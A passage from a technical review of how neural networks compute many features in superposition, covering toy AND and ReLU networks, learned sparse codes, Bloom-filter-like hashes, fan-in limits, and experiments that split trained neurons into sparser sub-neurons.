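The neurons with negative output weights helped correct false signals. For instance, inputs 3 and 4 weren't paired in the formula but shared two of the positive neurons, so activating them together produced some signal for "true". A third neuron, with a negative output weight, also responded to inputs 3 and 4 together and cancelled this signal. It hardly responded to inputs 3 and 11, which were paired in the formula, because its weights for them had opposite signs.

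The network had twice as many neurons as ANDs, so it could have used a separate neuron for each. Polysemantic neurons therefore don't prove that a network is short of neurons. Adler and colleagues suggest that training produces overlapping channels because there are many more ways to arrange channels with overlap than without it, but they haven't proved this.

They also placed a fixed dense encoding in front of such a network. The weights then looked random, but multiplying them by the encoding matrix revealed the same paired pattern.

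A larger experiment measured how many channels fit. The networks had 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons, and the target was true if any of up to 64 clauses was true, where each clause was an AND of four inputs. A neuron can contribute to a clause's channel if it has a positive output weight and positive weights from all four inputs. About half the neurons had positive output weights, and about half of their input weights were positive. This leaves j·ℓ/4 positive weights for j neurons with ℓ inputs each. Since each clause uses four weights per neuron, k clauses can have an average of about

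j·ℓ/(16k)

neurons each. (In this formula, k is the number of clauses.) With 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 clauses, the formula gives two neurons per clause, which is what the trained networks had. In all three network sizes, errors began to build up when this average fell below about 1.5 to 2, at roughly one clause per neuron.

The formula is only a rough limit because it ignores weights that several clauses share. With random signs, j/32 neurons would match any given clause by chance, no matter how many clauses there were. With 32 inputs, this equals the formula's limit at 64 clauses, so the formula can't hold for more than 64. These networks were also far from the information limit. A set of 32 clauses takes about 370 bits to specify, and the hidden layer of the middle-sized network has 1,024 weights, so it used only about a third of a bit per weight.

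Because j·ℓ is the number of connections into the hidden layer, a cap on fan-in should reduce the number of clauses in proportion. If a network still needed two neurons per clause and half its weights were still positive, a fan-in of r would allow about r/32 clauses per neuron. This assumes that training can choose which connections to keep. If each neuron instead received a random 16 of the 32 inputs, only about 5% of neurons would receive all four inputs of a given clause. In a network with 32 neurons, 16 of them with positive output weights, fewer than one positive neuron on average could contribute to that clause's channel.

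### Many small circuits in one network

The same approach works for functions other than ANDs. Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, showed how to place T small networks inside one large network if only k of them are active at a time. If each small network has P parameters, the large one needs about k·T·P parameters, up to logarithmic factors. So the number of small networks that fit grows with the number of weights in the large network, not just with its number of neurons.

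Their construction copies each small neuron to about log m of the m neurons in a layer of the large network. Averaging the copies gives the right value even if a few of them also receive signals from other active networks. With 1,000 small networks of ten neurons per layer and a large network of 1,000 neurons per layer, each small neuron has about seven copies, and each neuron in the large network holds copies of about 70 small ones. The small networks' inputs lie along random directions in the large network, so each of its neurons has dense input weights.

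According to a note added to *Circuits in Superposition* in August 2025, correcting its mathematics only slightly changes its main conclusions. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, which gives the corrected version, explains how errors build up. Active circuits leak small signals into inactive ones, whose weights are still part of the network. The next layer feeds these signals back into the active circuits. This error first appears in the second layer, so experiments with only one computing layer can't detect it.

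For T circuits with d neurons per layer, the corrected construction keeps average errors small if T is well below m²/(k·d²). If the error must be small for every circuit on every input, the limit is lower by another factor of about k, ignoring logarithmic factors. Both limits are still proportional to m², the number of weights in a dense layer.

The corrected version can also use sparse weights. It assigns each small neuron to S large ones, with at most one shared neuron between any two circuits. Each connection in a small circuit then becomes up to S² connections in the large network, so the average fan-in is at most about

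r ≈ T·d²·S²/m

The number of circuits per neuron, T/m, is therefore about r/(d²S²), which is again proportional to the fan-in. For circuits with four neurons per layer and five copies of each neuron, the fan-in must exceed about 100 before the small neurons outnumber the neurons in the large layer that holds them. Using fewer copies would lower the required fan-in, but a single shared neuron would then cause a larger error.

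*Circuits in Superposition 2* notes that each circuit can use only a small fraction of the large network's neurons. One author expects this to be true of basically any construction that computes in superposition over several layers.

*Rotations in Superposition* tests the framework with hand-coded networks that perform many rotations of two-dimensional inputs. According to a comment below the post, the corrected version works when T(d/m)² is below 0.004, which leaves little room for superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop. At that threshold, the large network must be more than 250 times as wide as each circuit before the circuits together have more neurons than it does. At 1,000 times the width, it could hold 4,000 circuits, with four circuit neurons for each of its own. Other constructions may not have the same threshold. A comment on *Ping pong computation in superposition*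 describes its method as free of noise and based on a very different principle.

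## Do trained toy networks that compute in superposition use dense or sparse connections?

The few toy networks that researchers have trained to compute in superposition include both sparse and dense ones. In one, each neuron responds strongly to only about a tenth of the features. In another, every neuron takes a sizeable input from every feature. Most of this difference is probably due to the different functions the two networks had to compute.

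### One hundred ReLUs on fifty neurons

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, as a test case for methods that break a network's weights down into meaningful parts. Each input feature is usually zero and otherwise a random number x between −1 and 1, and its target output is x + ReLU(x). A residual connection adds the layer's input directly to its output, so the neurons only have to supply ReLU(x).

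If neurons aren't shared between features, 50 neurons can compute 50 of the 100 ReLUs exactly and leave out the other 50. An active feature that the network leaves out adds a squared error of 1/6 on average, so the average loss per active feature is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 features alike, which looked like computation in superposition.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. In this network, a fixed random matrix first turns each feature into a direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. Two such directions typically overlap by about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, so the residual connection delivers each feature with small amounts of the other 99 mixed in. The neurons have to correct this as well. The task is equivalent to training a plain one-layer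 network on the target

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where x is now the whole list of features and M is a matrix that describes the unintended mixing.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the loss of 0.083. With random matrices, the loss at first fell almost linearly as the entries grew. According to Shi and colleagues, the advantage was greatest for entries of about 0.03, close to the amount of mixing in the original model. To test whether the mixing only helped training get started, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network on the mixed target and then continued training it on the clean one. The loss immediately rose to 0.083 or higher.

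The neurons' input and output directions lay mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace in which M has positive eigenvalues, which suggests why the extra disturbance makes the task easier. On average, ReLU(x) rises half as fast as x, so the linear part of the target is x/2 + Mx. The two terms reinforce each other in directions where M is positive and partly cancel where it is negative. Fifty neurons can then cover the positive directions and lose relatively little by neglecting the negative ones. Bhagat and colleagues did not fully work out the mechanism, and Shi and colleagues point out that their curves come from single runs without error bars.

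### Why the loss matters

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x), and trained the network to minimize the average fourth power of the error. In an online post of the same title, they credit the idea of changing the loss to a comment by Lucius Bushnaq. Their network has 100 input features, each active with probability 0.02, and 50 ReLU neurons without biases. A linear decoder turns the neurons' activations into 100 outputs.

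Under squared error, this network computed half of the features and ignored the rest, which confirms the earlier result for the clean target. Under fourth-power error, it computed all 100 about equally well. The researchers measured how much the error varied between features by dividing the standard deviation of the features' errors by their mean. The ratio was 0.999 under squared error, and it would be exactly 1 if half of the errors were zero and the others were equal. For the exponents 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, it was between 0.028 and 0.046.

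A short calculation for inputs with one active feature of value 1 shows why the exponent makes such a difference. The neurons have no biases and the decoder is linear, so the lower bound on cross-talk for linear readouts of stored features applies. Suppose every active feature produces an output of g instead of the correct value 1. With twice as many features as neurons, the squared errors on the other 99 outputs then add up to at least g² on average. The total squared error is at least

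(1 − g)² + g²

which is never below 1/2. Dropping half of the features also gives an average of 1/2, so sharing neurons can't improve on it. The fourth power depends on how the interference is distributed. The table assumes the best case, in which it is spread evenly over the 99 outputs.

| Network | Squared errors, summed over outputs | Fourth powers, summed over outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the features exact, half dropped | 0.5 | 0.5 |
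| All features shared, g = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.063 |
| All features shared, g = 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.0056 |

The fourth-power error is lowest at g = 0.82. In the trained network, an active feature's output was on average 0.81 times its correct value. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim attribute this shortfall to interference, since weakening the outputs of active features also reduces leakage into the many inactive ones. The gain from sharing was smaller than in the table. Dropping half of the features gave 28 times the trained network's loss, compared with 90 times in the table, though real interference is uneven and several features are often active together.

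Borobia and colleagues found a similar contrast in 400 small networks with up to 400 neurons. The smallest achievable cross-talk was 18.6 to 32.3 times the theoretical minimum after training on squared error, and 1.0002 times the minimum after training on the fourth power of the error. A high ratio means the network represents some features so faintly that reading them at full strength also amplifies everything else. As before, a ratio near 1 doesn't show how many connections a code uses.

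### The learned sparse code

In the fourth-power network, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the 5,000 input weights fall into two groups. Roughly 550 are large and positive, averaging 0.34, and the rest are slightly negative, averaging −0.02. The neurons with large weights for a feature form its codeword. Each codeword contains 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. Counting only the large weights, the code length s is about 5.5 and the fan-in r is about 11, which gives the packing ratio of two features per neuron.

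To test whether the choice of neurons identifies a feature, the researchers took the activation values that one feature produces and placed them on the neurons of another feature's codeword. This made the second feature the decoder's largest output for every pair of features with codewords of equal length.

The encoder largely determines the decoder. The decoder is almost a scaled version of the encoder's pseudoinverse, the matrix that comes closest to undoing the encoder's effect. Because the codewords overlap little, this pseudoinverse resembles the encoder, so the network reads each feature from roughly the same neurons that encode it.

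Given the list of codewords, three numbers describe most of the network: one value for all the large weights, one for all the small weights, and a scale for the decoder. A network built this way has 1.13 times the trained network's loss. The list of codewords can also be replaced with a designed one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim generated codes at random, then improved some of them by repeatedly swapping the neurons of two connections when this didn't increase the sum of squared overlaps. The table gives the losses for a code length of 5, which was the best length for designed codes.

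| Code, with three fitted numbers | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Random codewords | 1.90 |
| Random, every neuron in ten codewords | 1.67 |
| Random, overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Every neuron in ten codewords, overlaps reduced | 1.12 |
| The trained network's own codewords | 1.13 |

Five is also the most neurons each feature could use, according to the packing bound for codewords, if 100 features are to fit into 50 neurons without any two sharing more than one neuron. The trained code uses slightly more than five neurons per feature on average, so a few pairs of features must share two neurons.

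Most of the error left by the three numbers comes from variation among the large weights. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which explains about two thirds of this variation. But the weights also vary when every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim don't have an explanation for this.

Whether the network is sparse depends on which connections one counts. The researchers also trained a version with the original random embedding in 1,000 dimensions and found the same code. In that version, nearly all of a neuron's 1,000 input weights are non-zero, as in the constructions for inputs in superposition, and the sparse pattern appears only after multiplying the weights by the embedding matrix. Limiting the number of non-zero input weights would therefore be different from, and stricter than, limiting the number of features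 per neuron.

### Learned hashes and designed blocks

In *Neural networks learn Bloom filters*, Gibson (2026) found a similar code in a network trained on a different task. The input is a small set of tokens from a large vocabulary, each with a random positive strength. The network has to assign equal probability to these tokens and zero probability to all others.

A Bloom filter stores a set in little memory. It assigns each possible item a few positions in a row of bits, known as the item's hash, and adding an item switches those bits on. An item counts as present if all its bits are on. The filter never misses an item it has stored, but it sometimes reports an item that was never added, because other items have switched on all of that item's bits.

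In Gibson's network, the neurons act as the bits. Each token has large input weights on its own set of neurons, its hash. The layer levels out the activations, so a neuron's activation mainly depends on whether any active token uses it, and a token's output then depends on how many neurons in its hash are on. The neurons with large input weights for a token exactly matched those with large output weights. The network's errors also fit this explanation. Occasionally an absent token received about the same probability as the tokens that were present, and in the example Gibson examined, those tokens covered its whole hash. Tokens with one uncovered neuron received a much lower probability. Gibson calls the mechanistic explanation incomplete, partly because weights outside the hashes add some noise.

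According to the standard theory of Bloom filters, such a code makes the fewest errors when about half the neurons are on. If k tokens are active and each uses a share c of the neurons, the share that is on is about 1 − (1 − c)ᵏ, so the best c is about 0.69/k. Each neuron then reads about 0.69n/k of the n tokens, the same order as in the expander codes of compressed sensing. With 10,000 tokens and five active, that is about 1,300 tokens per neuron. At this density, a layer of 100 neurons would report roughly one wrong token per input, while a layer of 200 would make an error on fewer than one input in a thousand. Gibson does not establish how the density of the learned hashes compares with this optimum.

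Gibson's earlier construction, in *Ping pong computation in superposition*, is designed by hand and uses dense connections. It places many small circuits in one network and makes no errors as long as exactly one circuit is active at a time. The layer is divided into blocks, and the input carries two labels, each naming a block. The data start in the first named block. One label then pushes the neurons of every block except the second named one far below zero, so only that block can be active in the next layer. The data then keep alternating between the two blocks, and each move carries out one layer of the active circuit.

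Since every ordered pair of blocks can have its own weights, B blocks have room for about B² circuits, but each neuron then needs connections from all B blocks. If each block could receive data from only c blocks, the number of circuits would fall to about B·c, again in proportion to the fan-in.

### The learned dense circuit for universal AND

In the main setting of Newgas's experiments on universal AND, 100 binary inputs feed into 1,000 ReLU neurons, and a trained linear readout outputs the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs of inputs. Exactly three inputs are active at a time. Almost all correct outputs are therefore 0, so Newgas weighted the squared error to make three groups count equally: pairs with no, one and two active inputs. Newgas also used weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

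The first layer's weights take only two values for each neuron, in no visible pattern. Typical values are 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. Neither is close to zero, so every neuron has a fan-in of 100. For inputs a and b, the neurons fall into four classes. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, their activations are:

| Weights from a and b | Neurons, out of 1,000 | Neither active | Only a | Only b | Both |
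|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1 | About 560 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1, −0.25 | About 190 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25, 0.1 | About 190 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25, −0.25 | About 60 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To read a∧b, one adds the averages of the first and last classes, subtracts the averages of the middle two, and multiplies the result by 4. This gives 1 if both inputs are active and 0 otherwise. All 1,000 neurons contribute to each of the 4,950 outputs, though they are grouped into different classes for each pair of inputs.

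The circuit stayed dense even when the layer had 4,950 neurons, enough to give each pair its own neuron and compute every AND exactly. Newgas found that when about ten or more inputs were active, networks began to learn poorer solutions instead, particularly if they had no more neurons than inputs. One of these solutions outputs 0.4 times the number of active inputs in the pair.

Newgas gives an approximate argument, based on noise, for why training did not find the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues. Other active inputs add noise to each neuron, and the readout reduces this noise by averaging over neurons. In the sparse construction it averages only over the few neurons that read both a and b, while in the dense circuit it averages over the whole layer. With m neurons, n inputs and k active inputs, the variance of a reading is of order k²/m for the dense circuit and k/(√m·log²n)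 for the sparse one. The dense circuit therefore has lower variance in wide layers with few active inputs, as long as k grows more slowly than √m/log²n.

This comparison applies less well to the network that Newgas trained. For 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the sparse construction's formula sets the connection probability at 0.67 (with natural logarithms), which is hardly sparse. If each neuron instead connects to ten inputs, Newgas's formulas, with their constants included, give a variance of 0.027β for the sparse layer and 0.094β for the dense circuit, where β is an unknown factor that Newgas assumes is the same for both. The formulas leave out the sparse layer's systematic errors, which can average 0.2, so neither design has a clear advantage at this size.

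Other features of the training may have mattered more. Newgas argues that weight decay favours dense circuits because it penalises a computation less when it is spread over many small weights. The first layer also started out dense. When Newgas froze it at its random initial values and trained only the readout, the network found a similar solution, and two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. A dense random layer therefore already supports a workable solution, which leaves little pressure to remove connections during training.

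### Why one network is sparse and the other dense

The number of active inputs can't explain the difference, since it was about two in 100 in the ReLU network and three in 100 in the AND network. The AND network's greater width isn't a good explanation either, because Newgas found the same kind of circuit at almost every width. The tasks and losses differ more:

| | ReLU network | Token network | AND network |
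|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim | Gibson | Newgas |
| Input values | Between −1 and 1 | Positive | 0 or 1 |
| Each output depends on | One feature | One token | A pair of inputs |
| Loss | Fourth power | Difference between probability distributions | Weighted squared error, weight decay |
| Neurons that serve each output | 5 to 7 | A small subset | All |

In the AND task, every pair of inputs connected to the same neuron is useful for some output. A neuron with all 100 inputs can contribute to 4,950 ANDs, while one with 11 inputs can contribute to only 55. In the other two tasks, no output depends on a combination of features, so letting more features share a neuron adds interference without making it possible to compute any new function.

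The signs of the weights also matter. In the ReLU task, a feature with a value of −1 should produce an output of 0, but a neuron with a weight of −0.25 for that feature would receive +0.25 and become active. In the token task, a negative weight would let one active token hide another. Both tasks therefore favour weights that are positive or close to zero. Positive weights can't cancel, so two features can only have a small overlap if they share few neurons. If two features each use a random half of 50 neurons with equal positive weights, their average overlap is 0.5. If each uses five neurons, it is 0.1. In the AND task, inputs are never negative, so a negative weight can only lower a neuron's input, and a dense mix of positive and negative weights doesn't cause these problems.

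The loss may contribute too. A fourth-power loss penalizes a few large errors much more than many small ones, which is a reason to control the worst overlaps individually. Squared error is low as long as noise is small on average. None of the three studies trained its network on another study's task, or trained networks on the ReLU and AND tasks under the same loss, so the relative importance of these factors is unknown.

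### What a hard cap would change

None of these studies trained a network under a hard limit on the number of connections. The ReLU network comes closest, but about 4,450 of its input weights are small rather than zero. A typical neuron has 89 small weights, which sum to about −1.8, and 11 large ones, which sum to +3.7. The designed codes don't show whether the small weights are needed, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted their value in those codes too.

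Treating the decoder as a scaled copy of the encoder gives an estimate of the small weights' likely effect. When one feature is active, a feature that shares one neuron with it gets a reading of about 13% of the active feature's, and a feature that shares none gets −6%. If the small weights in both matrices were zero, these readings would be 18% and 0%. The small weights even out the interference, and because the loss depends on the fourth power of the error, the loss from interference falls by a factor of about three. In this example the benefit comes from the decoder's small weights, since the ReLU removes the effect of the encoder's. A cap on fan-in alone would still allow the decoder's small weights, but a cap on both fan-in and fan-out would not.

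For tighter caps, we can calculate the loss of idealised codes with exact zeros in both matrices. The losses in the table are for codes that store 100 features in 50 neurons with equal weights, where no two features share more than one neuron. Each loss is calculated with a single active feature of value 1 and the best output scale for that code.

| Fan-in | Code length | Other features that share a neuron with a given one | Interference with each, relative to the signal | Fourth powers of the errors, summed |
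|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 45 | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| 8 | 4 | 28 | 0.25 | 0.034 |
| 6 | 3 | 15 | 0.33 | 0.048 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.074 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.125 |
| 1 (half of the features dropped) | 1 | 0 | – | 0.5 |

At fixed width, a cap of ten connections would therefore still allow a loss 20 times lower than the loss from dropping half of the features, close to the factor of 25 measured for the best designed codes. Tighter caps raise the error. Inputs with several active features would raise it further, and training might fail to find a good code if it could keep only a few connections.

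In the row for a fan-in of two, the network can't distinguish two features with the same sign on one neuron, yet its fourth-power loss is only a quarter of the loss from dropping one of them. An experiment with a cap would therefore have to compare losses and also test whether features remain distinguishable, as the codeword swap does.

Capping fan-in would be just as informative for universal AND. For 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, with the sparse construction's averaging readout and a tolerance of 0.1, the counting bound on shared neurons requires a fan-in of at least 11, far below the 100 used in training. Training networks with caps between 11 and 100 would show whether the dense circuit is more accurate or only easier for training to reach.

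## What happens when the same number of connections is spread over more neurons?

If a network keeps the same number of non-zero connections but spreads them over more neurons, each neuron has fewer inputs. In image classifiers, this usually raises accuracy until the connections become too sparse for training to work well. Kong and colleagues attribute the gain to less interference between features that would otherwise share neurons, but their experiments don't establish that this is the reason.

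### Width without extra weights

Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020), in *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?*, asked whether large networks perform well because they have many weights or because they are wide. They widened each layer but kept the number of trainable weights the same by setting randomly chosen weights to zero before training and holding them at zero throughout.

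One of their tests used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Width here means the number of output channels in the first layer, and the later layers widen in proportion.

| Width | Weights, dense network | Accuracy, dense network | Accuracy with 11.7 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.7 million | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 90 | 22.8 million | 69.1% | 69.6% |
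| 128 | 45.7 million | 70.2% | 70.0% |
| 181 | 90.7 million | 70.9% | 70.7% |
| 256 | 180.6 million | 71.9% | 70.5% |

At width 181, the sparse network had about an eighth of the dense network's weights but still achieved 91% of the dense network's gain over the smallest network. At width 256, it achieved 65%. Test and training accuracy began to decline at around the same width, presumably because the neurons had too few connections by then.

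Golubeva and colleagues proposed an explanation based on the network's kernel rather than on features. The kernel measures how similar the hidden layer's activations are for any two inputs. They conjectured that a network performs best when its kernel before training is close to that of an infinitely wide dense network. Adding neurons brings the kernel closer by averaging out randomness, but removing connections from each neuron distorts it.

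For one hidden layer with N input connections in total, their approximate formula for the best balance can be rewritten in terms of fan-in r and width m:

r ≈ √N/2 and m ≈ 2√N

A dense layer of eight neurons that takes 784-pixel images as input has 6,272 input connections, so the formula recommends about 158 neurons with about 40 inputs each. In an experiment of this size on handwritten digits, the best accuracy and the smallest kernel distance occurred at similar widths. The recommended fan-in depends only on the number of connections, not on the number of features in the data.

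Widening also helped networks without a ReLU. With the number of weights fixed at 3,970, a linear digit classifier's accuracy rose from about 90% with five hidden neurons to 92.7% with 40. In a linear network the two weight matrices act as a single matrix, so how features are divided among the hidden neurons doesn't matter, and collisions on individual neurons can't explain the gain. A simpler possibility is that five hidden neurons confine the ten outputs to a five-dimensional space, a restriction that a wider layer removes.

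### Splitting trained neurons

Kong and colleagues start from a trained dense network instead of a random sparse one. Their procedure, fixed parameter expansion, replaces each neuron with α sub-neurons:

1. Train the dense network for 25 epochs (passes through the training data).
2. Divide each neuron's inputs into α groups of roughly equal size and give each group to one sub-neuron, which keeps the trained weights for those inputs.
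3. Copy the neuron's bias and all its output weights to every sub-neuron.
4. Remove the smallest weights in both matrices until the total number of non-zero weights is back to its original value.
5. Train for another 25 epochs, with the missing connections fixed at zero. The dense network also gets 25 more epochs.

Step 4 is necessary because copying the output weights adds connections. With 32 inputs, eight neurons and one output, splitting each neuron in two adds only eight weights to the original 264. The step matters much more in a classifier with many outputs. With 512 inputs, eight neurons and 100 outputs, splitting each neuron in four adds 2,400 weights to the original 4,896, so about a third of the resulting weights must be removed. In that case the procedure lowers fan-out as well as fan-in.

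Splitting a neuron can also change what the network computes. Suppose a neuron computes the AND of four binary inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −3, so that it responds only when all four are on. If two inputs go to each sub-neuron and both keep the bias of −3, neither sub-neuron can respond. If all four go to the same sub-neuron, it computes the AND as before.

*DUNE* (2026) describes a way to separate a polysemantic neuron's concepts without changing the network's behaviour. It gives each concept its own subunit and chooses the subunits' input weights so that they add up to the original weights. If no group of concepts clearly dominates an input, that input goes to all the subunits, with its weight divided equally. Separating concepts in this way doesn't change accuracy on its own. In their experiments, Kong and colleagues also train the split networks further, with more neurons available.

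### Collisions and coverage

In their theoretical argument, Kong and colleagues consider a task made of clauses, each the AND of k inputs. (Here k is the size of a clause, not the number of active features.) No two clauses share an input. A neuron covers a clause if it has connections from all k of the clause's inputs, and a collision occurs whenever a neuron covers two clauses.

In a dense layer of m neurons, every neuron covers every clause, so every pair of clauses collides m times. After a random split, each sub-neuron has connections from a random 1/α of the inputs. The chance that these include one particular clause is about (1/α)ᵏ, and the chance that they include two particular clauses is about (1/α)²ᵏ. There are now αm neurons, so a pair of clauses collides about

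αm · α⁻²ᵏ = m/α²ᵏ⁻¹

times on average. The expected number of collisions therefore falls by a factor of α²ᵏ⁻¹. For clauses of four inputs, this is 128 if α = 2 and 16,384 if α = 4.

The same calculation for a single clause gives the average number of neurons that cover it:

αm · α⁻ᵏ = m/αᵏ⁻¹

Coverage thus falls by a factor of 8 or 64. The same effect makes universal AND harder when a fixed number of connections is spread over more neurons, but it is stronger here because four inputs, rather than two, must connect to the same neuron.

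Kong and colleagues state that expansion preserves coverage with high probability. Their appendix derives the condition for this. To keep the probability that any of C clauses loses all its neurons below ε, the dense network needs

m > αᵏ⁻¹ ln(C/ε)

For eight clauses and ε = 5%, the proof requires at least 41 neurons when α = 2 and 325 when α = 4. The paper's main example has eight neurons. With eight neurons and α = 2, the proof's upper bound on the probability of missing a clause is 2.9, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

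The exact figures for that example, calculated here for 32 inputs and eight clauses, show how much coverage is lost. They don't account for the few weights that step 4 removes.

| | Dense | By clause, α = 2 | Random, α = 2 | By clause, α = 4 | Random, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 8 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| Fan-in | 32 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Neurons that cover a given clause, on average | 8 | 8 | 0.81 | 8 | 0.06 |
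| Clauses covered at least once, out of 8 | 8 | 8 | 4.6 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Expected collisions | 224 | 96 | 0.55 | 32 | 0.0001 |

Randomly splitting each neuron in two leaves three or four of the eight clauses uncovered, meaning that no neuron receives all of the clause's inputs. The chance that all eight stay covered is only about 1%. Splitting each neuron in four usually leaves no clause covered. The proof assumes that each sub-neuron draws its inputs independently, whereas the procedure divides them into disjoint groups. This hardly changes the result, since at α = 2 a given clause has a 56% chance of being covered with independent draws and a 57% chance with disjoint groups.

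Splitting by clause keeps all four inputs of a clause together. Every clause then keeps all eight of its neurons, because exactly one sub-neuron of each of them covers it. But each sub-neuron still covers four clauses at α = 2, so there are far more collisions than after a random split.

### Accuracy on the clause task

In the experiment, the network had to output "true" if all four inputs of at least one of the eight clauses were on. Half of the examples were true. Half of the false examples were near misses, with three of a clause's four inputs on, and the others were random. Kong and colleagues also added noise, so inputs that were on ranged from 3 to 3.5 and inputs that were off ranged from 0 to 0.5.

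After further training, the dense network reached an accuracy of 78.7%. Splitting at random with α = 2 raised this to 88.7%, and splitting by clause raised it to 99.4%.

Collisions alone can't explain this ranking. The network split by clause is over ten percentage points more accurate than the randomly split network, even though it has about 96 collisions by the table's count and the randomly split network has fewer than one. The two have the same width and almost the same fan-in, but clause splitting preserves coverage.

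Random splitting still improved on the dense network, even though it probably left several clauses uncovered. As Kong and colleagues write, a single neuron can't compute a clause unless it receives all of that clause's inputs, but the output can combine several neurons. If one neuron responds to the first two inputs of a clause and another to the last two, a threshold on their sum detects when both respond. However, half of one clause and half of another can produce the same sum, so an uncovered clause is harder to compute reliably, though not impossible.

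The dense network also had enough neurons. It could have given each clause its own neuron, with equal weights on that clause's four inputs and zeros elsewhere. Four inputs that are on add up to at least 12, while three on and one off add up to at most 11, so a bias of −11.5 and a small threshold at the output would solve the task without error. The dense network performed poorly because training didn't find this solution, which needs only 32 of the 256 input connections.

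The small networks of Adler and colleagues also shared neurons when they didn't have to, and Ivanov and colleagues cite Lecomte and co-authors, who argue that such sharing can arise incidentally. Kong and colleagues count collisions because a neuron that covers several clauses receives conflicting updates during training, which makes each clause harder to learn. On that reading, extra width helps training find a good arrangement, and the experiment is weak evidence about the maximum number of features eight neurons could hold.

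When Kong and colleagues varied the size of the problem, the relative gain from splitting shrank as the dense network got more neurons. With eight neurons, the gain grew with the number of clauses, then levelled off at about 16 clauses. They suggest that beyond this point even the wider network can't fully separate the clauses. The gain also levelled off for networks that started with 12 or 16 neurons.

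They repeated the experiment with a trainable linear layer in front of the classifier. For eight neurons and eight clauses, the average accuracy was 80.2% for the dense network and 85.7% for both kinds of split network. The more careful split here grouped inputs by the similarity of their weights. It did no better than the other split, probably because the extra layer can mix the inputs before they reach the sub-neurons, so the split no longer determines which inputs a sub-neuron can combine.

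In this version, the gain showed no clear trend with the number of clauses. Random splitting improved accuracy by 4 to 7 percentage points across the range from four to 32 clauses, with standard errors of up to about 2 points. If collisions between clauses were the main cause, the gain should have been larger with more clauses.

### Lower overlap and higher accuracy

To test whether splitting separates features, Kong and colleagues measured two quantities in the trained networks. Feature capacity is a score for how much of a dimension each feature has to itself, much like the dimensionality of Elhage and colleagues, added up over all features. Cosine similarity compares the input weights of two neurons and is averaged over all pairs. For networks that started with eight neurons and had 32 inputs, the averages over five trials were:

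| | Dense | Split by clause | Split at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total feature capacity | 3.9 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Average cosine similarity between neurons | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Among networks of different widths, those with larger changes in these measures also had larger gains in accuracy. Kong and colleagues take this correlation as direct evidence of the mechanism.

However, both measures would improve even if splitting didn't separate features, because a wider layer has more dimensions for features to occupy. The number of neurons at least doubled, while total capacity rose by less than 80%, so capacity per neuron fell. Extra width would also reduce interference in a densely connected layer. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that squared overlaps between tightly packed vectors are inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, in line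 with the Welch bound.

Cosine similarity falls as soon as the masks are applied. Suppose two neurons have a similarity of c, spread evenly over their inputs, and each is split in two at random. A half of one neuron and a half of the other share about a quarter of the original inputs. Their dot product is therefore about a quarter as large, while the product of their lengths is about half as large, so their similarity is about c/2. Two halves of the same neuron share no inputs, so their similarity is zero. For the networks in the table, this would reduce the average from 0.29 to about 0.14 before any further training, and the values measured after training were no lower.

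The correlation with accuracy has a similar problem, because it comes from varying the number of neurons in the dense network. Widening can help narrow networks the most, for several possible reasons, and it also changes their overlap measures the most. A correlation across widths doesn't show which change caused the other, or whether width caused both.

Comparing the two kinds of split is more informative because it holds width constant. Capacity and cosine similarity were nearly the same after both, but in the main example the difference in accuracy between them was larger than the gain from random splitting. These measures therefore don't capture everything that matters for the task.

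Kong and colleagues also traced which connections contributed to the output for each clause. Networks split by clause generally had a smaller share of connections that served more than one clause. This measure is closer to the proposed mechanism, but they describe the analysis as preliminary, and the difference wasn't large in every setting.

An experiment could separate the effect of collisions from that of coverage by holding coverage fixed. In one network, 16 neurons with 16 inputs each could cover two clauses apiece. In a second, eight of those neurons could cover four clauses apiece and the other eight none. Four neurons would cover each clause in both networks, but the first would have 16 collisions and the second 48. If the first were clearly more accurate after the same training, that would be better evidence for an effect of collisions than a correlation across widths.

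### Image classifiers

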